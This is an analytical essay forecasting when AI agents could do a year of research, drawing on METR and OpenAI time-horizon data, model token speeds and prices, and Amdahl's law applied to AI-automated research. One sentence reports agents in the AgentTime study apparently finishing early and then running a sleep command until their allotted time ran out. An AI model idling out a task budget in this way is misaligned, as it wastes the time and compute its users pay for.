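Google DeepMind published a similar chart when it released its model Gemini 4 Argon, though for only one period. In one internal test, Argon worked for eleven hours on a Python project of about 205,000 lines and proposed six ways to speed it up. Google rejected four because they might break something or weren't useful enough, according to Xataka's *Gemini 4 Argon es la nueva bestia de Google*. The two it kept cut the time to prepare long sessions by about 40% and the time to load the package by 21%. The run was clearly useful, but someone still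 had to judge which proposals to reject.

### Naam's 16 minutes

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam converted the two companies' charts into METR's units. He found that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He estimated what benchmarks would predict using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. Among models that METR has measured, the 80% horizon doubled with each rise of about five points on the index. On that basis, the models should have managed tasks of about nine hours at OpenAI and six hours at Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long as the real horizons.

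Naam's figure for OpenAI is more generous than the raw data because he raised the success rates to allow for impossible requests, requests too vague for anyone to satisfy, and failures of the agent's tools. He reports that the uncertainty about these cases changes none of his main conclusions.

METR's formula allows a rough check. A curve through October's 46% at about 2.8 hours and 35% at about 5.7 hours, the midpoints of the two bands on a logarithmic scale, gives a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. The exact match with Naam is partly luck, because this calculation leaves out his adjustment and uses only two bands. Still, an 80% horizon measured in minutes doesn't depend on unusual assumptions.

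### Counting the doublings from 16 minutes

A work-year is 120,000 minutes, so the number of doublings still needed is

log₂(120,000 / 16) ≈ 12.9

About 85 months remain until the end of 2033, so the 80% horizon would have to double about every 6.5 months. Starting from Google's nine minutes, it would need 13.7 doublings, one every 6.2 months. That is slightly more growth than METR's 50% horizon had over the past four years, when it doubled about 12 times, from GPT-3.5's 30 seconds to GPT-6 Astra's reported work week. Marcus's warning about extrapolation matters more over so many doublings. A baby may double its weight in its first four months, but it doesn't keep growing at that rate.

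Even so, a low starting point doesn't delay arrival for long if growth stays fast. At METR's latest pace of 3.6 months per doubling, the 80% horizon would go from 16 minutes to a work-year by autumn 2030. At the original pace of seven months, it would take until mid-2034, just outside the window. Naam estimates that the original AI 2027 scenario overshot real work by roughly a hundredfold, but he accepts that exponential growth would close a gap of that size in seven doublings.

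Naam's stronger argument is that the gap is widening. He says OpenAI's real 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than benchmarks implied. The published rates support this. Applying the formula to March's rates of 23% and 13% gives a 50% horizon of 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of 13 minutes. In the seven months to October, the 50% horizon doubled every five months, while the 80% horizon rose only from 13 minutes to 16. OpenAI's best models have been gaining 16.4 points a year on its internal version of the Epoch index. At five points per doubling, the 80% horizon should have grown nearly fourfold over those seven months.

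If both trends continued, agents at OpenAI would do half of all work-year tasks by about the end of 2030, but would not do 80% of them until about 2046.

### Vague requests and impossible ones

Flawed requests, rather than weak models, could explain the slow growth at 80%. A fixed share of requests may fail whatever the agent does, because the researcher left out something essential or asked for something that can't be done. These failures matter little when agents fail most tasks anyway, but an 80% success rate allows only 20% of tasks to fail. If 10% are bound to fail, they use up half the permitted failures.

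The next table repeats the calculation with different shares of hopeless requests, the same in March as in October. The shares are invented.

| Share nobody could complete | 80% horizon in March | 80% horizon in October | Doubling time | Work-year at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months | end of 2046 |
| 10% | 15 minutes | 26 minutes | 9 months | spring 2036 |
| 20% | 19 minutes | 44 minutes | 6 months | summer 2032 |

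Naam is right that allowing for hopeless requests barely closes the gap with benchmarks. Even if a fifth of requests were hopeless, the horizon would be 44 minutes, far short of the nine hours that benchmarks predict. But the same allowance cuts the doubling time from 19 months to six and moves arrival from the 2040s to inside the seven-year window. These numbers are fragile because they are extrapolated from two rounded percentages for tasks of several hours to tasks of a few minutes. Still, anyone who infers a slow trend from the 80% horizon needs to know how many of the failures were avoidable.

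Sceptics can fairly answer that handling vague requests is part of research, since a good colleague asks what was meant or explains why the request can't be met. But colleagues misunderstand each other too, and under OpenAI's standard, an agent fails a task if a person had to step in. A fair test would give human researchers the same requests and count their failures the same way.

### Which tasks researchers hand over

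The tasks in these figures are those that researchers chose to delegate, and their choices change. OpenAI reported in September that its researchers were increasingly delegating higher-level and longer work. The usual defence of the models, which is plausible, is that the two-to-four-hour tasks in October were harder than those in March, so the rise from 23% to 46% understates how much agents improved.

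The bias could also run the other way, because researchers learn what agents are good at and may stop giving them other tasks. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports OpenAI's warning that the rates depend partly on which tasks its staff delegate, so some of the rise may not reflect a gain in ability.

The selection of tasks more clearly supports the sceptics' case on the level of success. The count excludes tasks that no one would trust to an agent. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text that agents produced at OpenAI up to August. The classifier also left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which are more common in research than in routine programming. Agents' success rate across everything a researcher does in a year is therefore probably lower than the published rates.

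### Whose hours the figures count

Part of the gap between METR and OpenAI may come from whose working time is measured. METR times people who are new to the code, while OpenAI's researchers know their own systems. If the estimated times reflect that, the same job counts as shorter at OpenAI. Naam allows for a difference of up to tenfold, which would reduce his 33-fold gap at OpenAI to about threefold. At 50% success, the difference could account for the whole gap. METR's contractors took up to 18 times as long as insiders, and GPT-6 Astra's reported 40 hours is 18 times the 2.2 hours derived from OpenAI's rates.

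This makes METR's and OpenAI's results look much more consistent, but largely by accepting the sceptics' view of how capable models are now. The forecast is about an expert, so the insider's shorter hours are the right ones to count. A work week on METR's test would then be only a few hours of expert work, and the task length models can complete at 50% success would have to double 9.8 times, instead of 5.6, to reach a year of expert work.

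Part of this gap would probably close on long projects, as newcomers become insiders. Even if it didn't, reaching 9.8 doublings by the end of 2033 would require a doubling time of just under nine months, and OpenAI's 50% horizon has been doubling about every five months. The workplace data therefore support a wait well beyond 2033 mainly for people who require 80% reliability and think the agents themselves caused most of the failures at OpenAI.

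## How fast models think compared with people

METR and OpenAI both measure tasks by how many hours they take a person. How long a model takes depends largely on its serial speed, which is how fast one copy gets through a chain of thought where each step depends on the last. A language model normally writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. The usual estimate of its serial speed is therefore the number of tokens it writes per minute divided by a comparable figure for people.

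### Steinhardt's estimate

In 2023, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt estimated how fast people think in words per minute. People read about 300 words a minute, speak about 160 and can follow speech at about 400. Thought is harder to measure because people think in flashes of words rather than full sentences. Steinhardt used a study by Korba, which found that people think about 380 words a minute, or about 4,200 if each flash is expanded into full sentences. He chose 380 because it was close to most of the other numbers. That is about 500 tokens a minute, at four tokens to three words.

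To measure the models' speed, his helper Lev McKinney asked each one to count upwards from 1, stopped it after a set number of tokens and recorded the time. Comparing short and long runs separated the time per token from the delay before the model started. In April 2023, GPT-4 wrote 493 tokens a minute, almost exactly the human figure, and the smaller GPT-3.5 wrote 1,641.

Steinhardt's median forecast was that models would think at five times human speed in 2030. He gave a 50% chance that their speed would be between half and 20 times that of people. Larger models run more slowly, while better chips and software speed them up, and after more than ten hours with the data he was still very unsure which effect would be larger. He chose five partly because he thought further speed would bring little practical benefit.

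### Trading copies for speed

The forecast assumes that developers get as many tokens as they can out of each chip. Steinhardt argued that a developer can run each copy of a model k² times faster by reducing the tokens per chip by a factor of k.

*How fast can we perform a forward pass* (Steinhardt, 2022) derives a model's speed from how chips run it. To write a token, a model multiplies lists of numbers by a long series of matrices, which hold what it learned in training. The chip must first read each matrix from memory, which can take much longer than the arithmetic. In Steinhardt's example, an A100 chip needs 330 microseconds to read 16 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers but only 1.6 microseconds for the arithmetic, so it would spend more than 99% of the time waiting for memory.

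Providers avoid this waste by serving many requests at once. With 256 requests, the chip reads the matrices once for all of them. The arithmetic now takes 400 microseconds, so the chip is busy and each user waits only slightly longer than before.

Splitting each matrix across several chips shortens the wait. Four chips that each hold a quarter of a matrix cut the time for it from 25 microseconds to about six, and all four stay busy. If the pieces get much smaller, though, the chips again spend most of their time on memory. Suppose each chip holds a block of m by m numbers and serves b requests together. For each matrix, it has to do

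arithmetic = 2m²b operations

memory traffic = 2m² + 4mb bytes

Dividing both m and b by k cuts the arithmetic by k³ but the memory traffic by only k². Memory now sets the pace, so the step takes 1/k² of the time. Smaller blocks need k² times as many chips, however, and together these chips serve only 1/k as many requests. The number of tokens per chip per second therefore changes by a factor of

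(1/k) × k² × (1/k²) = 1/k

With k = 5, each copy runs 25 times as fast, and each chip produces a fifth as many tokens. A model that thinks at five times human speed would then think at 125 times human speed. The same chips could run one fast copy for every 125 slower copies they ran before.

Steinhardt also estimated how many copies a developer could run. He expected the computation used to train a leading model in 2030 to be enough for 1.8 million years of thought at human speed, with a middle range of 400,000 to 10 million. Each of these years is spent thinking day and night, so it equals 4.4 work-years. If training took 1.2 years, the same chips could run 1.5 million copies at human speed. By his rule for trading copies for speed, they could instead run 300,000 copies at five times human speed or 2,400 at 125 times.

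In his best-known illustration, 360,000 agents could each do a year of work in three days at 125 times human speed. This would use the whole training budget of computation in three days, so it would require about 150 times as many chips as the developer used for training. On the original chips, all the agents' work would take 1.2 years, although each agent would still finish its own year of work in three days.

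### Why the gain runs out

In theory, models could already have been much faster than people in 2022. Steinhardt calculated that a model like DeepMind's Chinchilla, which needs 160 matrix multiplications in a row for each token, could write a token in about 0.7 milliseconds on a large group of A100 chips. That is about 1,400 tokens a second, or 170 times human speed. By comparison, GPT-4 wrote eight tokens a second in spring 2023.

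Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* attributes much of the difference to latency, the fixed delay each time chips start an operation or exchange results. Steinhardt assumed a latency of one or two microseconds per multiplication and noted that it would eventually stop the gains. Epoch AI found that one common kind of exchange takes at least 30 microseconds on a machine with Nvidia's H100 chips, even for a single byte. If a model needed 160 such exchanges per token, they alone would take 4.8 milliseconds, limiting the model to about 200 tokens a second, or 25 times human speed, however many chips the developer added.

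Epoch AI agrees that without latency, doubling the cost per token would quadruple the speed. With latency, speed rises roughly with the cube root of memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, so doubling the speed takes eight times the bandwidth. Speed also falls with the square root of a model's size, so a model four times as large runs half as fast. Speculative decoding, in which the system guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks the guesses in one pass, can double the speed at no extra cost.

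The cheapest way to serve a model is slower than the latency cap. *Entries for July 14, 2026* (2026), a blog post on the economics of serving models, explains that a provider wants to fill each chip's memory and read all of it once per step, so the natural step time is memory capacity divided by bandwidth. For Nvidia's Rubin chips, this is 288 gigabytes divided by 20 terabytes a second, or about 15 milliseconds, which allows about 64 steps a second. This step time has stayed near 20 milliseconds for many generations of chips. If that continues, new chips will make tokens cheaper without making standard services much faster.

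### Speeds and prices in 2026

The measured speeds of leading models fit this well. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, reports an output of 62 tokens a second in its test results for *Claude Fable 5.1*. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports 53 for Claude Opus 5. Readings for GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort range from 45 in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* to 71 in its Korean edition, *GPT-6 Astra (Max) 지능, 성능 및 가격 분석*, so small differences between models mean little.

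If a person thinks at 500 tokens a minute, these speeds are five to nine times human speed. Steinhardt's median forecast for 2030 had come true by 2026, on standard services and with models much more capable than GPT-4.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $40 per million output tokens at standard speed and $80 for a fast mode that runs up to 2.5 times as fast. The premium for speed has fallen quickly. Willison (2026) noted in February that Anthropic's first fast mode, for Claude Opus 4.6, also gave 2.5 times the speed but cost six times the standard price.

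OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* likewise lists Fast mode at double the standard price of $50 per million output tokens. Vercel, which passes customers' requests on to models, lists a typical Fast mode speed of 84 tokens a second in *GPT-6 Astra (Fast)*, which is 1.2 to 1.9 times the speeds measured in standard mode.

Much larger gains have come from a different kind of chip. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second, 14 times its standard speed, on chips made by Cerebras. Cerebras' *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026) says each chip is the size of a silicon wafer and has 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory. The model's weights stay there, so the chip doesn't have to fetch them from slower memory for every token. A smaller model on the same kind of hardware had already passed 1,000 tokens a second in February,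 according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026).

At 750 tokens a second, Sol runs at 90 times human speed. That is close to the 125 times that Steinhardt thought developers could reach by sacrificing throughput, but Sol's speed required different hardware.

Buyers get less speed for their money than the k² rule predicts. Under that rule, twice the price should buy four times the speed, but buyers get at most 2.5 times. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6 Astra's Ultrafast mode at $300 per million output tokens, six times the standard rate. Six times the price should buy 36 times the speed, but the largest published gain, for the older Sol, is 14 times. Prices are only a rough guide to costs because they also reflect competition and scarce capacity. OpenAI is charging three times the standard rate for GPT-6.2 Astra's Ultrafast mode until the end of February 2027, and will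 charge six times after that.

### A work-year in tokens

A person who thinks at 500 tokens a minute for 2,000 hours gets through

500 × 60 × 2,000 = 60 million tokens

One copy of a model that writes 100 tokens a second produces 60 million tokens, the equivalent of a person's working year, in just under seven days. That is about 53 times faster than a person, who takes a calendar year. The model thinks 12 times faster and works 4.4 times as many hours, because it doesn't stop for nights, weekends or holidays.

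| Model and service | Tokens per second | Multiple of human speed | Time for 60 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, April 2023 | 8 | 1 | 85 days |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard | 45 to 71 | 5 to 9 | 10 to 15 days |
| Claude Fable 5.1, standard | 62 | 7 | 11 days |
| GPT-6 Astra, Fast | 84 | 10 | 8 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | 90 | 22 hours |

Generating 60 million output tokens costs little compared with a researcher's salary. At standard rates, it costs $2,400 with Claude Fable 5.2 and $3,000 with GPT-6 Astra. Astra's Ultrafast mode raises the cost to $18,000. There are also charges for the files an agent reads and the notes it rereads, which can add a lot on a long project. The agent would need these notes because 60 million tokens is 57 times as much text as Astra can process at once.

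Many copies of a model working at once can produce the same amount of text far sooner than one copy, without any of them thinking faster. *Entries for July 14, 2026* estimates that one rack of Rubin chips can serve about 2,000 requests at 64 tokens a second each, or 128,000 tokens a second. At that rate, the rack produces a work-year's worth of tokens in eight minutes. Each copy has by then written 30,000 tokens, the equivalent of one hour of human thought. Work that splits into 2,000 independent one-hour tasks would therefore take eight minutes. If every step depends on the one before, a single copy has to do all the work, which takes 11 days.

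### Whether tokens measure thought

The figure for people is the least reliable number in this comparison. Models often write out their reasoning in full sentences, so the right human figure is arguably Korba's 4,200 words a minute, which is 5,600 tokens a minute, or 93 a second. A work-year would then be 672 million tokens, and the model that writes 100 tokens a second would need 78 days instead of seven. Claude Fable 5.1 would think at two thirds of human speed.

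The conversion from words to tokens is uncertain too. Steinhardt suspected that a word might equal 1.5 or even two tokens. At two tokens per word, 380 words a minute becomes 760 tokens a minute, and every multiple in the table falls by a third.

Models also differ in how many tokens they need. Fable 5.1 used 110 million output tokens on Artificial Analysis' main set of tests. GPT-6 Astra used 54 million and scored higher, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. Fable appears to generate tokens faster, but even at Astra's slower measured speed of 45 tokens a second, Astra would finish writing in about two thirds of the time Fable needs. If the number of tokens needed differs by a factor of two between models, it could easily differ by more between models and people.

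Much of this text is reasoning that the user never sees. At its highest effort setting, Astra takes 214 seconds on average to start its answer and 19 minutes to finish a task from the tests. One setting lower, it takes half as long and scores 55 instead of 57. How long a model thinks therefore depends as much on the effort setting as on the hardware.

Token counts may also understate how fast models are compared with people. Steinhardt pointed out that a model's output is often finished work, such as code or an argument with references, which takes people far longer to produce than to think of. A person might think of a function in seconds but spend ten minutes writing it.

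When a model uses tools, writing tokens faster doesn't speed up its work by the same factor, because it still has to wait for programs to run and web pages to load. Cerebras tested GPT-5.6 Sol on GDPval, a set of office and professional tasks, and found that Ultrafast mode finished them 5.6 times as fast as standard mode. If Ultrafast mode wrote tokens the full 14 times as fast, about 12% of the original time must have been spent on something other than writing tokens, so even a model that wrote tokens instantly would have finished less than nine times as fast.

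### How long agents take

Measuring how long an agent takes to do a job avoids the problem of comparing tokens with thoughts. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) gave three agents 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks, including programming, office software, web research and automated research. They removed the benchmarks' time limits, let each agent decide when it had finished, and ran the timer where the agents couldn't access it. The median run took 13 minutes for Claude Fable 5.1, 10 for GPT-6 Astra and 6 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

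The study didn't time people on these tasks, but in a preliminary experiment the researchers asked agents to estimate how long a task would take them and how long it would take a skilled professional. Claude Fable 5's estimates for the professional were about four times its estimates for itself, and Sol's were about three times. At those ratios, one copy of a model would need 500 to 670 hours to do a year of a professional's work, or three to four weeks without a break. The estimate based on token count is 11 days for Fable 5.1.

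These ratios are the models' own estimates and are probably too low. In the main experiment, Sol's forecasts of its own run times were about three times too high on average. If its estimates of human times are accurate, it works about nine times as fast as a professional. METR, which timed people, also found agents several times faster on the tasks the agents complete. These results are hard to reconcile with a human speed of 4,200 words a minute, which would make standard models slower than people. A human speed of 500 tokens a minute gives more believable results, though it may overstate the models' speed advantage by a factor of about two.

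Agents can also get faster without writing tokens faster. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports simulated run times of about 40 minutes per task for Astra and 75 for Sol. Astra also scored higher (72.6% against 65.7%). But Sol usually finished first on the 222 tasks in *AgentTime*, so neither model was faster on both tests.

A fast agent could use the time it saves to think more. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested something close to this by telling agents how long to work. The longest time they requested was typically 16 times the shortest. Scores were the same at both for nearly two thirds of tasks and higher at the longest for only about a quarter.

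Many of these tasks have a definite end, and some agents had nothing left to do. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, the agent appeared to finish and then ran a command to sleep until its time was up. Extra time helped a lot on some longer jobs. On one OSWorld task, Fable 5.1 scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked for an hour.

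## Whether faster thinking makes research faster

If a project has 50 steps, and each takes a person a week and depends on the result of the step before, one researcher needs about a year to finish it. Fifty researchers also need about a year, because only one of them can work at a time. But one researcher who works 50 times as fast finishes in a week. Fifty people can match that only if the steps don't depend on each other.

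Most research lies somewhere in between. A common way to describe this is to raise the number of workers, or copies of a model, to a power below one:

effective labour = speed × copies^λ

If λ is 1, the work divides perfectly among workers, and if it is 0, extra workers add nothing. With λ at 0.4, which is a harsh assumption, 50 times as many workers give 50^0.4, or 4.8 times the effective labour, while making the original workers 50 times as fast gives 50 times the effective labour.

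This parallelisation penalty exists partly because some steps must wait for others, and partly because large groups take effort to manage and people duplicate each other's ideas. AI copies may need less management, since they can share notes instantly. But copies of one model think alike, so they may duplicate each other's work more than people do.

The size of the penalty determines whether a developer should pay for speed or for copies. Anthropic's fast mode gives up to 2.5 times the speed at twice the price per token, so the same budget runs a fifth as many copies. Fast mode yields about 30% more effective labour if λ is 0.4, but about a fifth less if λ is 0.7. The two options break even when λ is about 0.57.

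### Three imaginary companies

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland, a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, ask how much faster AI research would go if its researchers were both very fast and very numerous. They compare three imaginary companies:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
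| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | All at the median of a leading AI company | Some of the world's best, but mostly typical technology workers | All at the level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years |

NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company a few years from now. AutomatedCorp's 50 years represent one calendar year in which AI researchers work 50 times as fast as people. AutomatedCorp has few chips only because the same amount of computing is spread over 50 imaginary years.

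The argument compares imagined companies. SlowCorp has 800 ordinary engineers and one week, while NormalCorp has 4,000 better engineers, a year and the same amount of computing. Most people would expect SlowCorp to find far fewer improvements. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's total progress in at most a tenth of its year. AutomatedCorp has a similar advantage over NormalCorp, with 50 times as long to work and more and better staff. It should therefore make progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and their best guess is about 20 times. These estimates cover only progress in algorithms. AI also improves because companies buy more chips, and fast researchers would not speed that up by the same factor.

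The comparison already applies a parallelisation penalty to the staff numbers. NormalCorp has five times as many people as SlowCorp, and AutomatedCorp has 50 times as many as NormalCorp. The comparison assumes λ is about 0.7 for the smaller increase and only 0.3 for the larger one, so each increase multiplies effective labour by about three. With the extra time included, effective labour rises about 160-fold at each step, before counting the better staff. A 20-fold gain in progress is therefore already much smaller than the increase in effective labour.

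The 50-fold speed is also less extreme than it sounds. It includes a factor of three for working around the clock, so a copy would need to work at most about 17 times as fast as a person does during working hours. By token count, the fastest commercial services already exceed that. The more demanding assumption is that every copy is as good as the world's best researchers.

To explain why the two steps should bring similar gains, the post uses the example of aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people and have the same computers. To them, a company of human researchers would be AutomatedCorp. Most people's intuition about SlowCorp suggests that the aliens would be wrong to argue that faster researchers would achieve little because computing was the real limit. Humans who make the same argument need evidence that returns start to fall at human speed in particular.

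Such evidence might exist, because the companies differ greatly in how much computing each researcher has. SlowCorp has 650,000 chip-years for each researcher-year, NormalCorp has 2,500 and AutomatedCorp has one. SlowCorp's staff could hardly think of enough experiments to use all their chips, while AutomatedCorp's staff would be short of chips most of the time.

The AI researchers could still run many experiments. Greenblatt and Lifland assume that by then algorithms will be good enough to train a model of GPT-4's quality with about 15,000 chip-hours. If a fifth of the chips are used to run the researchers, each researcher could run one such experiment every two weeks of calendar time, which would be like two years of thinking time for the researcher.

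### Whether small experiments are enough

One objection is that companies have already balanced their spending between chips and staff. A company that can choose freely will buy more of whichever brings the larger gain per dollar, until the gains are about equal. From that point, a large cut in either could hurt much more than an equally large increase would help. Similarly, a farmer with a hundredth of the usual water grows much less wheat, but a hundred times the usual water hardly improves the harvest.

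Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that this matters much. The computing available for research had grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, so the balance between labour and computing changed enormously, yet progress continued. Companies also can't hire employees who think 50 times as fast at any salary, so their present balance of labour and computing is little evidence of what such employees would be worth.

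A critic in the comments replied that what matters is the number of experiments close in size to the largest models, not total computing. The largest models grew as chips became more plentiful, so companies never had many experiments of that size. If the critic is right, we can learn little from past growth about what happens when labour grows and the number of large experiments doesn't.

The reply was that this would stop progress only if experiments at a smaller but still large scale were almost useless, which seemed implausible. If necessary, the AI researchers could aim for a final model roughly 1,000 times smaller, perhaps trained with about 10²⁵ operations. Making up for the smaller size would take a little over four years of progress in algorithms at the normal pace, or under three months at 20 times that pace.

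The critic agreed that this could work, but doubted that researchers could have invented tool use or reasoning models by experimenting on models as small as GPT-2. Those models weren't capable enough to show whether the ideas worked. This is a good argument against relying on very small experiments, but it doesn't establish how large they have to be. In 2026, models much smaller than the best ones can use tools and reason, so small experiments can test ideas they couldn't have tested in 2019.

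People who train models have similar disagreements. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports the views of five current or former employees of leading AI companies on a hypothetical company with 30 digital copies of each worker, all thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The company would have its usual supply of chips, plus enough to run the copies. They thought AI progress might go 2 to 20 times as fast, and most said the main limit would be the time experiments take to run. One said that experiments were already waiting for chips.

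According to the interviews, small experiments would gain the most, because most of the time they take is spent by people writing code. Large runs would gain less, since researchers usually find the bugs at small scale first. The interviewees disagreed most about how much the choice of experiments could improve. One argued that people already choose well and that noise in the results limits further improvement. Another thought that a few experiments produce most of the value, so better choices could help a great deal.

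The interviewees were five people from the interviewers' own networks, a small and probably optimistic sample. The interviews took place in March 2024, before companies could watch agents do much research. More recently, METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop further acceleration, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. However, Anthropic redacted the detailed analysis of bottlenecks, and its models are still far from matching AutomatedCorp's staff.

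### Amdahl's law

A rule from computer engineering shows how much waiting matters. Amdahl's law gives the gain from speeding up only one part of a job:

speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w) / s)

Here w is the share of the original time spent waiting for things that faster thinking can't speed up, and s is how many times faster the rest goes.

If half of a year-long project is spent waiting for experiments and the researcher thinks 50 times as fast, the six months of thought shrink to less than four days. The six months of waiting remain, so the project goes 1.96 times as fast. If only a tenth is spent waiting, the project goes 8.5 times as fast and takes about six weeks.

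Once thinking is fast enough, shortening the wait helps far more than speeding up thinking further. In the half-and-half project, making thinking 500 times faster instead of 50 barely changes the total time. Halving the waiting time instead raises the overall speedup from about 2 times to 3.8 times.

The law also shows how much waiting the earlier estimates imply. If speed were the only advantage of Forethought's imaginary workers, a twofold gain would mean that waiting takes up 48% of a project done at human speed, and a 20-fold gain would mean about 2%. Greenblatt and Lifland's 20-fold gain from thinking at 50 times human speed corresponds to about 3%. A share that small is hard to believe for research that needs large training runs, unless the researchers use their extra thinking time to get more out of each run.

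Amdahl's law assumes that a fast researcher follows the same plan as a slow one, but a fast researcher would probably change the plan to some extent. Someone with a month to think during each day-long experiment can analyse the last result more thoroughly, find flaws in the next design and stop a failing run early. If that made the average experiment twice as informative, a project split evenly between thinking and experiments would go nearly four times as fast, instead of twice as fast.

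### Newman's objection to AI 2027

Steve Newman's *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* applies the law to AI 2027, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. It explains that the scenario's forecast starts with how long people would need for each stage without AI's help or extra chips. The median is 3.4 years from a superhuman programmer to a superhuman AI researcher. Reaching a superintelligent AI researcher would take another 19 years, and reaching a system far better than the best people at every cognitive task would take 95 more.

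The forecast then divides these times by how much AI speeds up the work. It assumes a factor of 5 once there is a superhuman programmer, 25 with a superhuman researcher and 250 with a superintelligent one. With these factors, 117 years of human work take less than two years.

Newman objects that gains this large require nearly every part of the work to speed up. Developing a model also involves cleaning data, designing tests, managing training runs and checking safety. Newman gives the example of 200 activities that each make up at least 0.1% of the work. If AI gives little help with ten of them, those ten still take at least 1% of the original time, so the work as a whole can't go more than 100 times as fast.

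Greenblatt replied that the forecast's definitions of its milestones rule this out. A superhuman AI researcher can do the whole job of the best human researcher, including the ten awkward activities. Even if it is no better than a person at those ten, it does them 30 times as fast. Greenblatt drew a comparison with pure mathematics, where a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians, all thinking 1,000 times as fast, would surely speed up the field more than a thousandfold, however varied their work is.

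Newman accepted that the argument from Amdahl's law had rested mainly on a misreading of the milestones. But he still thought that going from a superhuman programmer to a researcher that good at everything would take people longer than the forecast's range of 1.5 to 10 years. Until then, AI would be incompetent at some tasks, and running it faster would not help with those.

Computing is then the main thing an all-round AI researcher would have to wait for, and Greenblatt agreed that it could matter a lot. He guessed that the best employees of an AI company get ten times as much out of its chips as the median employee does. An AI that surpassed the best employees by twice that gap would get a hundred times as much as they do. But no human has ever been in that range, so there is no evidence that researchers could learn that much more from experiments.

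Hardware also breaks, and faster thinking doesn't make a technician arrive any sooner to fix it. A commenter with experience of data centres pointed out that faulty chips, cables and cooling need technicians with spare parts, and that a fault can damage a training run without the software detecting it.

### How much of a year is thought

Amdahl's law predicts very different gains for different fields. The waiting shares in this table are rough guesses, but they differ so much that the order of the fields is probably right.

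| Kind of research | Assumed share of waiting | Speed-up at 10 times human speed | Speed-up at 50 times | Length of a year-long project at 50 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure mathematics | 1% | 9.2 | 34 | 11 days |
| Machine learning on small models | 10% | 5.3 | 8.5 | 6 weeks |
| Machine learning with large training runs | 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 6 months |
| Laboratory biology | 70% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 8.5 months |
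| Clinical trials | 95% | 1.05 | 1.05 | 11.4 months |

Mathematicians rarely have to wait for experiments, and programs such as Lean can check a formal proof without a human referee. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that formal and theoretical fields will speed up first for this reason. These fields have already sped up. Hindustan Times' *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers* reports that OpenAI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in autumn 2026 and then published solutions to more than 300 open questions in one day.

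Machine learning appears twice in the table because its experiments can take minutes or months. A fast researcher has a strong reason to choose questions that can be studied with small models, which would move much of the field towards the faster row.

In a biology lab, cells grow and animals age at the same rate no matter how fast the scientist thinks. One of Forethought's interviewees argued that in such fields, the best use of abundant thinking might be to design labs that produce physical results much faster. If automation halved the waiting time in the biology row, a year-long project would take a little over four months.

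Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), which covers 207,000 research sessions, provides some evidence about how scientists divide their time. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥*, researchers spend 28.6% of their time collecting data, 27.6% analysing it, 16% writing and 7.1% on ideas and hypotheses. If data collection went no faster and everything else went 50 times as fast, research as a whole would go 3.3 times as fast. Some data collection is just downloading files, so the true limit on the speedup is higher on average, though not for field biologists.

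Anthropic's economists also modelled how much more research AI could produce in different fields. According to *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), output in statistics and computer science roughly doubles with AI's present abilities and rises at most 15 to 16 times if AI takes over every step that isn't physical. The economists call these scenarios rather than forecasts. If their model behaves like Amdahl's law, a 15-fold limit means that about 6 or 7% of the work even in these two fields is physical.

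Faster thinking helps clinical trials least, because doctors have to wait to see what happens to patients. Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, a newsletter that relies on chatbots and is a weak source, reports a discussion between Lotte Bjerre Knudsen, who helped develop the GLP-1 drugs for diabetes and obesity, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Knudsen suggested that developing some molecules might take one year instead of four, but both expected whole drug programmes to still take several years. Software that matches patients to trials could reduce the waiting by speeding up recruitment.

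The slow fields matter for the seven-year forecast because the forecast covers every kind of research. Suppose a model first becomes good enough to run a year-long biology study in the middle of 2033. Even if it thinks 50 times faster than a human, the study would still take 8.5 months. The results would arrive in 2034, after the forecast window closes, even though the model might have had the ability in time.

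### More ideas than anyone can test

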